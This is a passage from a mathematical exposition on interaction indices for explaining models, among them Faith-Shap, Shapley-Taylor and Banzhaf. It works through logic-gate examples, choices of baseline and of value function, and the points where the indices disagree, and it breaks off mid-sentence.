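Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency do not determine a unique set of scores at order 2. Tsai and colleagues also require the scores to be the best fit under some weighting of the subsets. Every weight must be positive, and all except those on the empty and full sets must be finite. They prove that Faith-Shap is the only index that meets this requirement and the other four.

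Most of the requirements translate into conditions on the weights. Every best fit of this kind is linear. Symmetry holds if and only if the weight of a subset depends only on its size. Efficiency holds if and only if the empty and full sets have infinite weight, which makes the fit exact on those two sets. The dummy requirement must then determine the remaining weights.

Suppose we take the AND of inputs 1 and 2, add a third input that is wired to nothing, and fit single features only. If subsets of one feature had twice the weight of subsets of two, the best fit would give inputs 1 and 2 a score of 4/9 each and the disconnected input 1/9. With equal weights, inputs 1 and 2 get 1/2 each and the disconnected input gets 0. Only equal weights give the disconnected input 0 with three features, and the Shapley regression uses them.

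At order 2, the same test has no force with three features. If one of them never matters, scores for the other two and their pair fit the function exactly under any weights. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the weights of subsets with one and two features. Each input of AND3 then gets

$$a = -\frac{w_2}{3(w_1+w_2)},$$

which can be any number between −1/3 and 0. The value −1/6 follows only if the same weights apply at every maximum order, so that order 1 settles them for order 2. As $w_1$ grows relative to $w_2$, the score approaches 0, the Shapley-Taylor score. For three features, Shapley-Taylor is therefore the limit of a regression that cares almost exclusively about getting single features right.

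Faith-Shap uses the best-fit premise to single out one score, as Shapley-Taylor uses the interaction distribution axiom. Tsai and colleagues consider the best-fit premise more natural, because the Shapley value is already a best fit and faithfulness to the model is a large part of its appeal. But the Shapley value is also an average over random orders, and Shapley-Taylor extends that property. The two descriptions give the same numbers for single features but different numbers for pairs, and the four requirements don't determine which description to extend.

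### Faith-Banzhaf

If we give all subsets equal weight and drop both exact constraints, we get the Faith-Banzhaf index. The fit now has a free constant, as in the regression for the Banzhaf value. On AND3 at order 2, the constant is 1/8, each input gets −1/4 and each pair gets 1/2.

The predictions are 1/8 with no input on, −1/8 with one, 1/8 with two and 7/8 with three. The error is 1/8 in size on all eight subsets, and its sign alternates with each added input. Scores for single inputs and pairs can't reproduce any part of this alternating pattern, so all of it remains as error. The total squared error is 1/8, less than Faith-Shap's 1/6, because this fit doesn't have to be exact when no inputs or all three are on. But its input and pair scores add up to 3/4 instead of 1.

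In place of efficiency, Faith-Banzhaf satisfies a version of the merger property for pairs. If we merge inputs 1 and 2, the merged input's score with input 3 equals the sum of the two separate pair scores. For example, merging two inputs of AND3 leaves a two-input AND, whose only pair gets $1 = 1/2 + 1/2$. Each pair in a four-input AND gets 1/4, and two of these add up to the 1/2 that a pair gets in AND3. Faith-Shap gives each pair of the four-input gate 3/10, so two of them add up to 3/5 instead of 1/2. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Banzhaf is the only best-fit index that combines this property with linearity, symmetry and dummy, provided there are at least three features. At the maximum order, its scores are the Banzhaf interaction scores.

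The fit predates the name Faith-Shap. In *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, Marichal and Mathonet (2010) trace it to Hammer and Holzman, who solved it for orders 1 and 2, and to Grabisch and others, who later solved it for every order.

### A game with 11 people

To compare the indices, Tsai and colleagues use a game in which a group $S$, drawn from 11 people, works on a task and earns

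$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |S| \le 1,\\[2pt] |S| - p\binom{|S|}{2} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each of 11 people contributes 1, the task needs at least two people, and any two people fail to cooperate with probability $p$. Returns diminish as the group grows. At $p = 0.1$, two people earn 1.9 and all 11 earn 5.5. At $p = 0.2$, earnings peak at 3 for groups of five or six and fall to 0 for all 11.

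Tsai and colleagues argue that a good explanation should give each person about 1 and each pair about $-p$. At maximum order 2, the five indices give:

| Index | Person, $p=0.1$ | Pair, $p=0.1$ | Person, $p=0.2$ | Pair, $p=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.19 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.11 | 1.08 | −0.21 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
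| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.21 |

Only the two fitted indices come close to both expected numbers. The Banzhaf interaction index gets the pairs about right, but at $p = 0.2$ it gives each person almost nothing. Tsai and colleagues find this misleading because every group of two to ten people earns something.

The disagreement comes entirely from the two-person minimum. Without it, the game would have no effects above pairs, and both Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor would give 1 per person and $-p$ per pair. The paper describes the game as second order, which is true only without the minimum. The minimum lowers the earnings of the 11 single-person subsets, out of 2,048 subsets in total, by 1 each. This moves the Faith-Shap scores by only 1/22 per person and 1/110 per pair. Shapley-Taylor takes each person's score from those 11 subsets, so that score drops from 1 to 0. The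 scores must still add up to the same total, so the pair scores rise, from −0.1 to 0.1 at $p = 0.1$.

Faith-Shap's predictions are within 0.14 of the true earnings for every group of two or more, but it predicts 0.95 for one person working alone, who earns nothing. Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts 0 for one person, but its predictions for groups of five or six are 3 too low at either value of $p$. At $p = 0.2$, all Shapley-Taylor scores are 0, so it predicts that every group earns nothing.

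### Does Shapley-Taylor ignore the subsets in between?

Tsai and colleagues use this example to argue that the interaction distribution axiom generally removes information from the lower-order scores, since a single feature's score depends only on what it does by itself. They argue that the pair scores must then account for everything else, and can't do so faithfully. At $p = 0.2$, the earnings of groups of two to ten people have no effect on any score.

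That last point depends on the symmetry of the game. A Shapley-Taylor pair score averages derivatives over all sets of other features, so it does use the intermediate subsets. They affect how the pairs divide their total, but not the total itself, which depends only on the full set, the empty set and the single features. When all pairs are interchangeable, they share the total equally, so the intermediate subsets don't affect their scores. They do affect the scores in Shapley's glove market, $x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - x_1x_2x_3$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are parallel switches and $x_3$ is in series with them. Shapley-Taylor gives each parallel switch 2/3 with the series switch and gives the two parallel switches −1/3 with each other. Computing these scores requires the outputs with two switches closed. The criticism is therefore correct about the total for pairs in any game, but about the individual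 pair scores only in symmetric games.

The defence of Shapley-Taylor is that each score below the maximum order is an exact effect, measured from the baseline, although Dhamdhere and colleagues concede that scores at the maximum order mix pair effects with larger ones. Switching on one input of AND3 does nothing by itself, so its score is 0. One person alone earns nothing in the 11-person game, so that score is also 0. Faith-Shap's score of −1/6 can't be such an effect, because switching on an input of AND3 never lowers the output. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) add in *KernelSHAP-IQ* that nobody has found a general expression for Faith-Shap's lower-order scores in terms of discrete derivatives.

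They also count it as a disadvantage that the scores depend directly on the maximum order. An AND gate with four inputs shows how much:

| Maximum order | Faith-Shap: input | Pair | Triple | Shapley-Taylor: input | Pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | | | 1/4 | | |
| 2 | −1/5 | 3/10 | | 0 | 1/6 | |
| 3 | 1/20 | −1/5 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the order rises to 4, the gate stays the same, but the Faith-Shap score of an input changes sign twice, and the score of a pair goes from 3/10 to −1/5 when triples are allowed into the explanation. Someone who had read 3/10 as "these two switches work together" would then have to drop that reading. At order 4, both methods give the whole output to the set of all four inputs.

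A set's Shapley-Taylor score also changes, but only once, when the maximum order first exceeds the set's size. From then on, it is the set's Möbius coefficient. The change can be large. In the 11-person game at $p = 0.1$, going from order 2 to order 3 raises each pair's Shapley-Taylor score from 0.1 to 1.9, which is what two people earn together, and each triple gets −0.6. Faith-Shap scores change less, with each person's score falling from 0.95 to 0.80 and each pair's rising from −0.09 to just above 0. The negative pair score was evidence for Faith-Shap because it matched the lack of cooperation, but it was the best summary available only at order 2 and disappears at order 3.

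Faith-Shap gives each input of the three-input majority function 1/3 and each pair 0, so unlike Shapley-Taylor at order 2, it distinguishes this function from AND3. But the plain average $(x_1+x_2+x_3)/3$ gets the same scores, so they suggest that the inputs don't interact at all. Dhamdhere and colleagues objected when the Shapley interaction index also gave these pairs 0.

An exact effect at the baseline is more useful for some baselines than for others. Tsai and colleagues explained a language model that rates film reviews as positive or negative, using an empty text as the baseline. A word's Shapley-Taylor score at order 2 is then the change in the rating when that word is added to an empty review. This score is easy to interpret, but few people want to know how the model rates one-word reviews. In a positive review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", Faith-Shap gave "Never" and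 "forgot" negative individual scores and the pair a score of 0.818.

### Estimating the scores

Because Faith-Shap solves a regression, we can estimate it by running the model on a sample of subsets and fitting the scores to the results. Tsai and colleagues counted how many runs each index needed before the average squared error of its pair scores fell below 0.001. They used 15-word film reviews and a 17-feature data set from a bank's marketing campaign.

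| Index | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |

The comparison is partly between estimation methods. Faith-Shap used a regression with a penalty that favours few nonzero scores, while the other two indices relied on sampling random orders. Fumagalli and colleagues later proved that the Shapley interaction scores of pairs also solve a weighted least-squares problem, and built a regression estimator for them that outperformed earlier methods. Their order-2 approximation keeps the Shapley values from order 1 and adds pair terms, whereas Faith-Shap fits the single and pair scores together. Each approximation is optimal for its own objective, so calling one the best fit means little unless we know which errors the regression counts and which scores it can change.

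## What changes when "absent" is defined differently?

All the indices so far used the same value function, in which an absent input takes the value 0. Replacing absent inputs with something else gives the same gate at the same input a different value function, so the credits change even if we keep the same index.

### Fixed baselines

Suppose the XOR lamp is lit because switch 1 is up and switch 2 is down, so the input is (1,0). With a baseline of 0, input 1 gets all the credit, even though flipping switch 2 would turn the lamp off. This happens because input 2 already equals its baseline, so the value function never includes a case in which switch 2 is up. Other baselines include such cases.

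| Baseline | Output at baseline | Input 1 | Input 2 | Pair | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 and 0 |

The columns for the inputs and the pair are Möbius coefficients. With the baseline (1,1), only switch 2 differs from its baseline, so it gets all the credit. With the baseline (0,1), both switches differ, and the lamp is already lit at the baseline. Moving either switch alone turns it off, but moving both leaves it lit, so there is no net change in output to divide.

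One formula covers AND, OR and XOR. Write the gate as $a(x_1+x_2) + c\,x_1x_2$, where $(a,c)$ is $(0,1)$ for AND, $(1,-1)$ for OR and $(1,-2)$ for XOR. For an input $x$ and a baseline $b$, Fumagalli and colleagues give the coefficients of such functions, which here become

$$m(\{i\}) = (x_i-b_i)(a + c\,b_j), \qquad m(\{1,2\}) = c\,(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2),$$

where $j$ is the other input. The pair's coefficient is 0 as soon as one input equals its baseline, so a fixed baseline reveals a joint effect only between inputs that both differ from it.

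At the input (1,1), the baseline (1,0) removes the joint effect from all three gates. Input 2 gets 1 in AND, 0 in OR and −1 in XOR, and input 1 always gets 0. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the AND case to show that two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Credits of 1/2 and 1/2 divide the change in output from (0,0) to (1,1), while credits of 0 and 1 divide the change from (1,0) to (1,1).

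### Exchanging on and off

Two switches in series compute AND, since the lamp lights only when both are closed. If the input is (0,0), with both switches open, and the baseline is (1,1), with both closed, a feature is "present" when its switch is open. Opening either switch turns the lamp off, and opening the other changes nothing more. The coefficients are therefore −1 for each input and +1 for the pair, which are those of OR with the signs reversed.

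De Morgan's law explains the reversal. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so a lamp in a series circuit is dark exactly when at least one switch is open. The value function for AND is therefore 1 minus an OR of the present features. The same law turns OR into 1 minus an AND. XOR keeps its coefficients because flipping both switches never changes its output.

| Gate | Input (1,1), baseline (0,0): constant, each input, pair | Input (0,0), baseline (1,1): constant, each input, pair |
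|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 1 |
| OR | 0, 1, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| XOR | 0, 1, −2 | 0, 1, −2 |

The AND pair has a coefficient of +1 in both cases. In the second case, though, the single inputs have negative coefficients, so the +1 means that the inputs are substitutes, as in the house-price model, because either switch alone is enough to turn the lamp off.

A baseline of 0 also depends on which switch position we label 0. If we swap the labels so that an open switch is 1, the zero baseline changes from "both open" to "both closed". *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that an average baseline avoids this problem in a linear model, so gender, for example, gets the same credit however we encode it.

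Research on AND and OR patterns in language models uses the same exchange. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) shows that an OR interaction between words is an AND interaction with masked and unmasked words swapped. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracts both kinds from 50 open models. A text of $n$ words has $2^n$ masked versions, but the method returns $2^{n+1}$ effects, half of them AND and half OR. The outputs alone can't determine that many numbers, so the method looks for a split in which few effects are large. Whether a group of words counts as an AND or an OR therefore depends partly on the choice to favor sparse explanations.

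### A random baseline

We can also average over several baselines instead of choosing one. Suppose we set each absent input to 0 or 1 by flipping a fair coin. For the input (1,1), the AND gate's average output is then 1/4 with no inputs present, 1/2 with one present and 1 with both.

| Gate | Constant | Each input | Pair | Shapley, each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
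| OR | 3/4 | 1/4 | −1/4 | 1/8 |
| XOR | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 | −1/4 |

The Shapley value gave AND and OR the same credits under the zero baseline, but here it gives them different credits because it divides the difference between the output and its average. A series lamp (AND) is lit in only one of the four switch positions and a parallel lamp (OR) in three, so there is more credit to divide when the series lamp is on. In XOR, the credits are negative because the lamp is off at (1,1) but lit in half of all positions.

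XOR also becomes a pure interaction when the baseline is random. Each input had a coefficient of 1 under the zero baseline, but now fixing one switch still leaves the lamp lit half the time, so neither input has an effect of its own.

These numbers have a long history in the study of Boolean functions. Code an input as $z_i = 1$ when it is on and $z_i = -1$ when it is off. The gates become

$$\text{AND} = \tfrac14(1 + z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2), \quad \text{OR} = \tfrac14(3 + z_1 + z_2 - z_1z_2), \quad \text{XOR} = \tfrac12(1 - z_1z_2).$$

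The products of the $z_i$ are called parity functions, and the sum is the function's Fourier expansion. O'Donnell and Tan prove that every function of such inputs has exactly one. (They code "true" as −1, which reverses the sign of the terms with an odd number of inputs.)

The expansion matches the table because $z_i$ averages to 0 over a fair coin. Any product with an absent member therefore drops out, so $v(S)$ is the sum of the terms whose members all lie in $S$, which is the property that defines the Möbius coefficients. The argument works for any number of inputs. In XOR3, the only term besides the constant is the one that involves all three inputs.

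At another input, only the signs of the terms change. For XOR at (1,0), the pair's term is +1/2, so each switch gets a Shapley value of 1/4. Switch 2, which got no credit under the zero baseline, now gets half.

The squared coefficients, excluding the constant, add up to the variance of the output over all inputs. For XOR the variance is 1/4, and all of it comes from the pair. For AND and OR it is 3/16, and a third of it comes from the pair.

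Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, conclude that AND and OR each consist of the same XOR interaction plus single-input effects. The interaction has the same size in both functions but opposite signs. They define an interaction as the variance that no smaller set of features can explain, and prefer this definition because it rules out contradictory descriptions of the same function. But the definition requires a distribution of inputs, and they hold that the correct one is the distribution of the data.

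XOR is a pure interaction only because each switch is equally likely to be on or off. If each switch is independently on 90% of the time, the coefficients at (1,1) are 0.18 for the constant, −0.08 for each input and −0.02 for the pair. Most of the effect belongs to the single inputs because the other switch is usually on, so turning a switch on usually turns the lamp off.

### Feeding the network the average

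Each absent input can instead be set to 1/2, the average of a fair coin. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as averaging the outputs if the features are independent and the function is a weighted sum of products of distinct inputs. The polynomials for the gates have this form, but the ReLU networks give different outputs from these polynomials when both inputs are strictly between 0 and 1, including when both are 1/2.

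The AND network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, outputs 0 when both inputs are 1/2. Raising one input to 1 increases the output to 1/2, and raising the other increases it to 1. Each step adds 1/2, so there is no joint effect. The OR network outputs 1 in all three cases. The XOR network outputs 1, 1/2 and 0, respectively.

| Network | Average output: each input, pair | Inputs set to 1/2: each input, pair |
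|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 0 |
| OR | 1/4, −1/4 | 0, 0 |
| XOR | 0, −1/2 | −1/2, 0 |

The same XOR network is a pure interaction under one procedure but has no interaction under the other. A different network with the same truth table could give different numbers in the last column, because the truth table doesn't determine the network's output at 1/2.

### Inputs that move together

In real data, features are rarely independent. As an extreme case, suppose one handle moves both switches, so the two fair bits are always equal. We can then average over absent features in two common ways.

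The interventional value function draws the absent features from their usual distribution and ignores the values of the present ones. (Some researchers call it marginal.) The conditional value function draws them only from cases that match the present features:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{N\setminus S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

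Take AND at (1,1). With no input present, both functions equal 1/2, since the handle is up half the time. With input 1 present, the interventional function still lets input 2 be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its value is 1/2. The conditional function infers from $x_1 = 1$ that input 2 must also be 1, so its value is 1. The coefficients for inputs 1 and 2 and the pair are:

| Function | Interventional | Conditional |
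|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 |
| OR | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 |
| XOR | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Input 1 alone | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, −1/2 |

The conditional value function gives the same coefficients for AND, OR and a network that copies input 1. It uses only the outputs at inputs that occur in the data, which are (0,0) and (1,1), and all three networks have the same outputs there. XOR outputs 0 at both inputs, so all its conditional coefficients are 0.

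For AND, each input's Shapley value is 1/4 under both value functions, even though the interaction between the inputs changes from positive to negative. That change is visible only in the coefficients or an interaction index.

If the two fair bits are equal with probability $q$, the pair's coefficient in AND is $q/2$ under the interventional function and $1 - 3q/2$ under the conditional one. At $q = 1/2$ the bits are independent and both coefficients are 1/4. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proves that the two approaches agree for any model with independent features. As $q$ increases from 1/2, the interventional coefficient gradually rises and the conditional one gradually falls, reaching 0 at $q = 2/3$.

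A further option, different from both, is to draw each absent feature separately from its own distribution. For bits that are always equal, this is the same as the random baseline of two fair coins, so AND again has coefficients of 1/4 throughout. Sundararajan and Najmi use this example to show that even the total credit changes. It is 3/4 with separate draws and 1/2 when the absent features are drawn together.

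### The case for each definition

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional function on causal grounds. They distinguish the features of an object in the world from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Even if the two switches share a handle in the world, we can set one number in the algorithm and leave the other alone. The inputs cause the output regardless of how the real features are causally related. Setting the present inputs while the others follow their usual distribution gives the interventional function.

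The main example is the network that copies input 1, with two input bits that are always equal. At (1,1), the conditional Shapley values are 1/4 each, although the network ignores input 2. This is consistent with the dummy requirement, which applies to the value function, because learning that input 2 is 1 raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. The interventional credits are 1/2 and 0, because the network never uses input 2.

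Janzing and colleagues also compared the two approaches on linear models, and the interventional credits had smaller errors. This adds little to the argument, because they defined a feature's true credit as its weight times its distance from the mean, which for a linear model is exactly the interventional Shapley value.

Supporters of the conditional function object that the interventional one evaluates a model on inputs that never occur. In AND with a shared handle, the coefficient of 1/2 for the pair depends on the outputs at (1,0) and (0,1). The objection has little force for a hand-set gate, because we know those outputs and intended them. It has more force for a trained network, where those outputs may not have been shaped by any training example. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack that exploits this, in which a model discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones that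 the explanation method generates.

Credit for an unused feature can also be welcome. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls this indirect influence and reports that researchers disagree about whether it is a merit or a paradox. Someone auditing a lending model may want to know that its decisions track ethnicity through the applicant's address, even if ethnicity is not an input, whereas someone debugging the model needs to know which inputs it uses. The conditional function also requires a model of how the features depend on one another, and that model adds its own errors.

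Sundararajan and Najmi show how serious those errors can be when the conditional function uses only the training data. If none of a case's feature values occurs elsewhere in the data, any one of them identifies the case. Every feature then gets the same credit, whatever the model does. In their linear model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had no effect on the prediction, but the conditional method still gave them credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made the credit equal for all ten features.

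The conditional method has also been reported to violate linearity, but the counterexample omits an unused feature from the calculation for one function and includes it in the calculation for the sum. When the same features are included throughout, the credits for the separate functions add up to the credits for their sum.

Sundararajan and Najmi recommend a single, deliberately chosen baseline. For example, a rejected loan applicant can't become younger but may be able to finish school. If the baseline has the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change. They prove that the Shapley value with a fixed baseline is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and two further conditions on units and monotonicity. The theorem takes the baseline as given, so it can't be used to choose one. When there is no obvious baseline,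 they suggest averaging over random ones.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of "absent". *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional function as standard, while Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional one as the default for tree models of tabular data. They consider credit that changes with the baseline a problem only when researchers don't state the baseline or when they present the result as the only correct one.

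## Where do the indices disagree most?

The table compares five indices on the three-input gates, with a baseline of 0 and a maximum order of 2. Each cell gives the score of an input, then the score of a pair. In the first two rows, the first score comes from a value for single features and the second from its interaction index.

| Index | AND3 | OR3 | XOR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value and interaction | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, −1/2 | 1/3, 0 |
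| Banzhaf value and interaction | 1/4, 1/2 | 1/4, −1/2 | 0, 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0, 1/3 | 1, −2/3 | 1, −2/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6, 1/2 | 5/6, −1/2 | 1/3, 0 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4, 1/2 (constant 1/8) | 3/4, −1/2 (constant 1/8) | 0, 0 (constant 1/2) |

Every index scores a pair as the pair's Möbius coefficient plus a share of the triple's. The share is 1/3 under Shapley-Taylor and 1/2 under the other four, which therefore agree on every pair in the table. The triple's coefficient is 1 in AND3 and OR3, so Shapley-Taylor's pair scores differ from the others by 1/6. In XOR3 the coefficient is 4 and the difference is 2/3. The input scores of Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap differ by the same amounts in each network.

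Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap therefore disagree most on XOR3. Shapley-Taylor assigns 1 to each input and -2/3 to each pair, while Faith-Shap assigns 1/3 to each input and 0 to each pair. The Banzhaf scores are all 0, as they would be for inputs that have no effect on the output.

### Different gates with the same scores

With no inputs on, all these gates output 0. Let $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ be a gate's outputs with one, two and three inputs on. An order-2 explanation of a symmetric gate has only two different scores, $a$ for each input and $b$ for each pair, so it can't preserve all three outputs. Substituting the outputs into the Möbius coefficients shows what each index keeps. For Shapley-Taylor,

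$$a = f_1, \qquad b = \frac{f_3}{3} - f_1,$$

and for Faith-Shap,

$$a = \frac{f_1+f_2}{2} - \frac{f_3}{6}, \qquad b = \frac{f_3-f_1-f_2}{2}.$$

Shapley-Taylor never uses $f_2$, the output when exactly two inputs are on, so its scores can't tell a reader what that output is. OR3 and XOR3 differ only in $f_2$ and therefore get the same explanation. The same is true of AND3 and majority.

Faith-Shap does use $f_2$, but only in the sum $f_1 + f_2$. That sum is 1 for both XOR3, which outputs 1 with one input on and 0 with two, and the majority function, which does the opposite. Faith-Shap gives both functions 1/3 per input and 0 per pair. The Shapley value and interaction index don't distinguish them either, because the Shapley value depends only on $f_3$ and the interaction index gives the same pair score as Faith-Shap.

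The Banzhaf scores of XOR3 are all 0, so by linearity we can add XOR3 to any function without changing its Banzhaf scores. For example, OR3 is the sum of XOR3 and a gate that outputs 1 only when exactly two inputs are on. That gate therefore has the same Banzhaf scores as OR3, even though it outputs 0 when all three inputs are on.

| Index | Two gates with the same scores | Inputs on when the gates differ |
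|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | OR3 and XOR3 | two |
| Shapley, Faith-Shap | XOR3 and majority | one or two |
| Banzhaf, Faith-Banzhaf | OR3 and "exactly two" | one or three |

Faith-Banzhaf gives the last two gates different constants, 1/8 and −3/8, so its full fit does distinguish them.

Using two indices can recover information that each one loses alone. For a symmetric three-input gate, Shapley-Taylor gives $f_1$ and $f_3$, and Faith-Shap gives $f_1+f_2$, so together they determine the whole truth table. Comparing indices also takes little computation once the model's outputs are available. Thies and colleagues can calculate up to ten indices from one fitted tree model, because each index is a different weighting of the same Möbius coefficients.

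### XOR3 as an additive function

Faith-Shap's scores for XOR3 describe the function $(x_1+x_2+x_3)/3$. The table compares its predictions with the gate and with two other fits.

| Inputs on | XOR3 | Faith-Shap | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Total squared error | | 8/3 | 16/3 | 2 |

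Faith-Shap's prediction is 2/3 too low when one input is on and 2/3 too high when two are on. Rounding its predictions to the nearest output gives the majority function, which is wrong on all six of these subsets. Guessing 1/2 on each of them would give a squared error of 3/2 instead of 8/3.

Faith-Shap is still the best fit that its constraints allow. As with AND3, giving each pair a score of $b$ lowers each input's score by $b$, and also lowers the predictions with one or two inputs on by $b$. The total squared error is $3(2/3+b)^2 + 3(2/3-b)^2$, which is smallest at $b = 0$. The pair scores are therefore zero because no other value would improve the fit, and the error of 2/3 in each of those predictions measures the interaction that the fit leaves out.

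On AND3 and OR3, Faith-Shap's error on the same subsets is only 1/6. In general, the error is one sixth of the triple's coefficient, so it is four times as large on XOR3. A reader can't see this difference from the scores alone, but could find it by comparing their sums with the model's outputs on a few subsets.

### Disagreement about the sign

No pair in the table of gate scores has a positive score under one index and a negative score under another, but this can happen with more features. Tsai and colleagues consider a family of 11 who can each build and run a wind turbine. Every turbine earns 3, and building $x$ of them costs $x + 2\ln(x+1)$, so each additional turbine is cheaper than the one before. The family already owns one turbine, so a member who takes part alone pays nothing and earns 3. Two members have to build and together earn only about 1.8.

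For a pair of members, the discrete derivative is about −4.2 when no other members take part and positive otherwise. The last column shows each index's weight on the negative case.

| Index, order 2 | Member | Pair | Weight when nobody else takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 3 | −0.29 | 2/11 |
| Shapley interaction | 1.55 | −0.12 | 1/10 |
| Faith-Shap | 1.20 | 0.07 | 1/22 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.65 | 0.09 | 1/512 |
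| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.19 | 0.09 | 1/512 |

Tsai and colleagues expect a positive interaction, because costs per turbine fall as more people join. A positive sign is a reasonable summary for larger groups, but a negative sign is more useful to two people deciding whether to start together, since they would earn less together than either would alone. The indices use the same derivatives and differ only in how much weight they give the smallest group.

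### Raising the maximum order

With three inputs, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap disagree only at order 2. Both give the Shapley value at order 1 and the Möbius coefficients at order 3. Each cell gives the scores of an input, a pair and the triple, leaving out sets larger than the order.

| Maximum order | OR3, Shapley-Taylor | OR3, Faith-Shap | XOR3, Shapley-Taylor | XOR3, Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
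| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1, −2/3 | 5/6, −1/2 | 1, −2/3 | 1/3, 0 |
| 3 | 1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 1, −2, 4 | 1, −2, 4 |

At order 3, both indices distinguish OR3 from XOR3, and Faith-Shap no longer represents XOR3 as additive. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction scores don't depend on the maximum order, so these indices still give each pair of XOR3 a score of 0 and only add a score of 4 for the triple.

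The user chooses the maximum order. In *shapiq*, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) present a software package for computing these indices and describe this choice as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, with the Shapley value the simplest option and the Möbius coefficients the most accurate. Raising the maximum order from 2 to 3 with three features increases the number of scores from 6 to 7, while raising it from 2 to 10 with ten features increases the number from 55 to 1,023.

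Exact scores can also be hard to interpret. In XOR3, the absolute values of the seven coefficients add up to 13, although the output is 1. In a ten-input XOR gate, the absolute values add up to 29,524, but the signed coefficients add up to the output, 0.

### A theorem about XOR3

Aghilar and colleagues base their case against signed pair scores on a theorem about XOR3. They set absent inputs by fair coin flips instead of to 0, which makes the gate a pure interaction. Besides the constant, only the triple has a nonzero coefficient, which is +1/2 if the gate outputs 1 and −1/2 if it outputs 0.

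Their theorem divides the indices into two groups. The first, which they call faithful, includes Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap and gives every pair 0. The second, which they call projective, includes the Shapley interaction index and gives each pair +1/4 or −1/4. They conclude that the first group erases the interaction at the level of pairs, while the second makes it look like a pair effect.

The proof assumes that a pair's score in the first group depends only on the pair's own coefficient. For this gate, that is true at a maximum order of 3 or more but false at order 2, where the pairs have to absorb part of the triple's effect. When the gate outputs 1, the pair scores are:

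| Index | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/6 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/4 | 0 |
| n-Shapley | 1/4 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The theorem's zeros belong to the order-3 column. The proof mentions "order ≥ 3" where it introduces the first group, and a computer check by Aghilar and colleagues supports this reading. They calculated the scores exactly for all 16 input combinations of a version with a fourth, disconnected input. The first group's pair scores were all below $10^{-10}$, which is impossible at order 2. n-Shapley is in the first group at order 3 but in the second at order 2, so the theorem partly compares maximum orders rather than kinds of index.

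At order 3, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both describe the three-input XOR gate (XOR3) completely and correctly, giving each pair 0 and the triple 1/2. The interaction disappears only if we ignore the triple's score. At order 2, both indices give the pairs nonzero scores, but these scores are ambiguous. For example, a function with three real pair effects of 1/6 and no triple effect would get the same Shapley-Taylor scores as XOR3.

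The broader claim that order-2 scores lose information is still correct. Shapley-Taylor gives OR3 and XOR3 the same order-2 scores, and Faith-Shap gives XOR3 and majority the same scores. The maximum order is the same on both sides of each comparison.

### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

To separate the three parts of a feature's contribution, Aghilar and colleagues measure how much the model's expected squared error falls when feature $i$ becomes present, given that the features in $C$ already are. Call this gain $G_i(C)$. The three parts are

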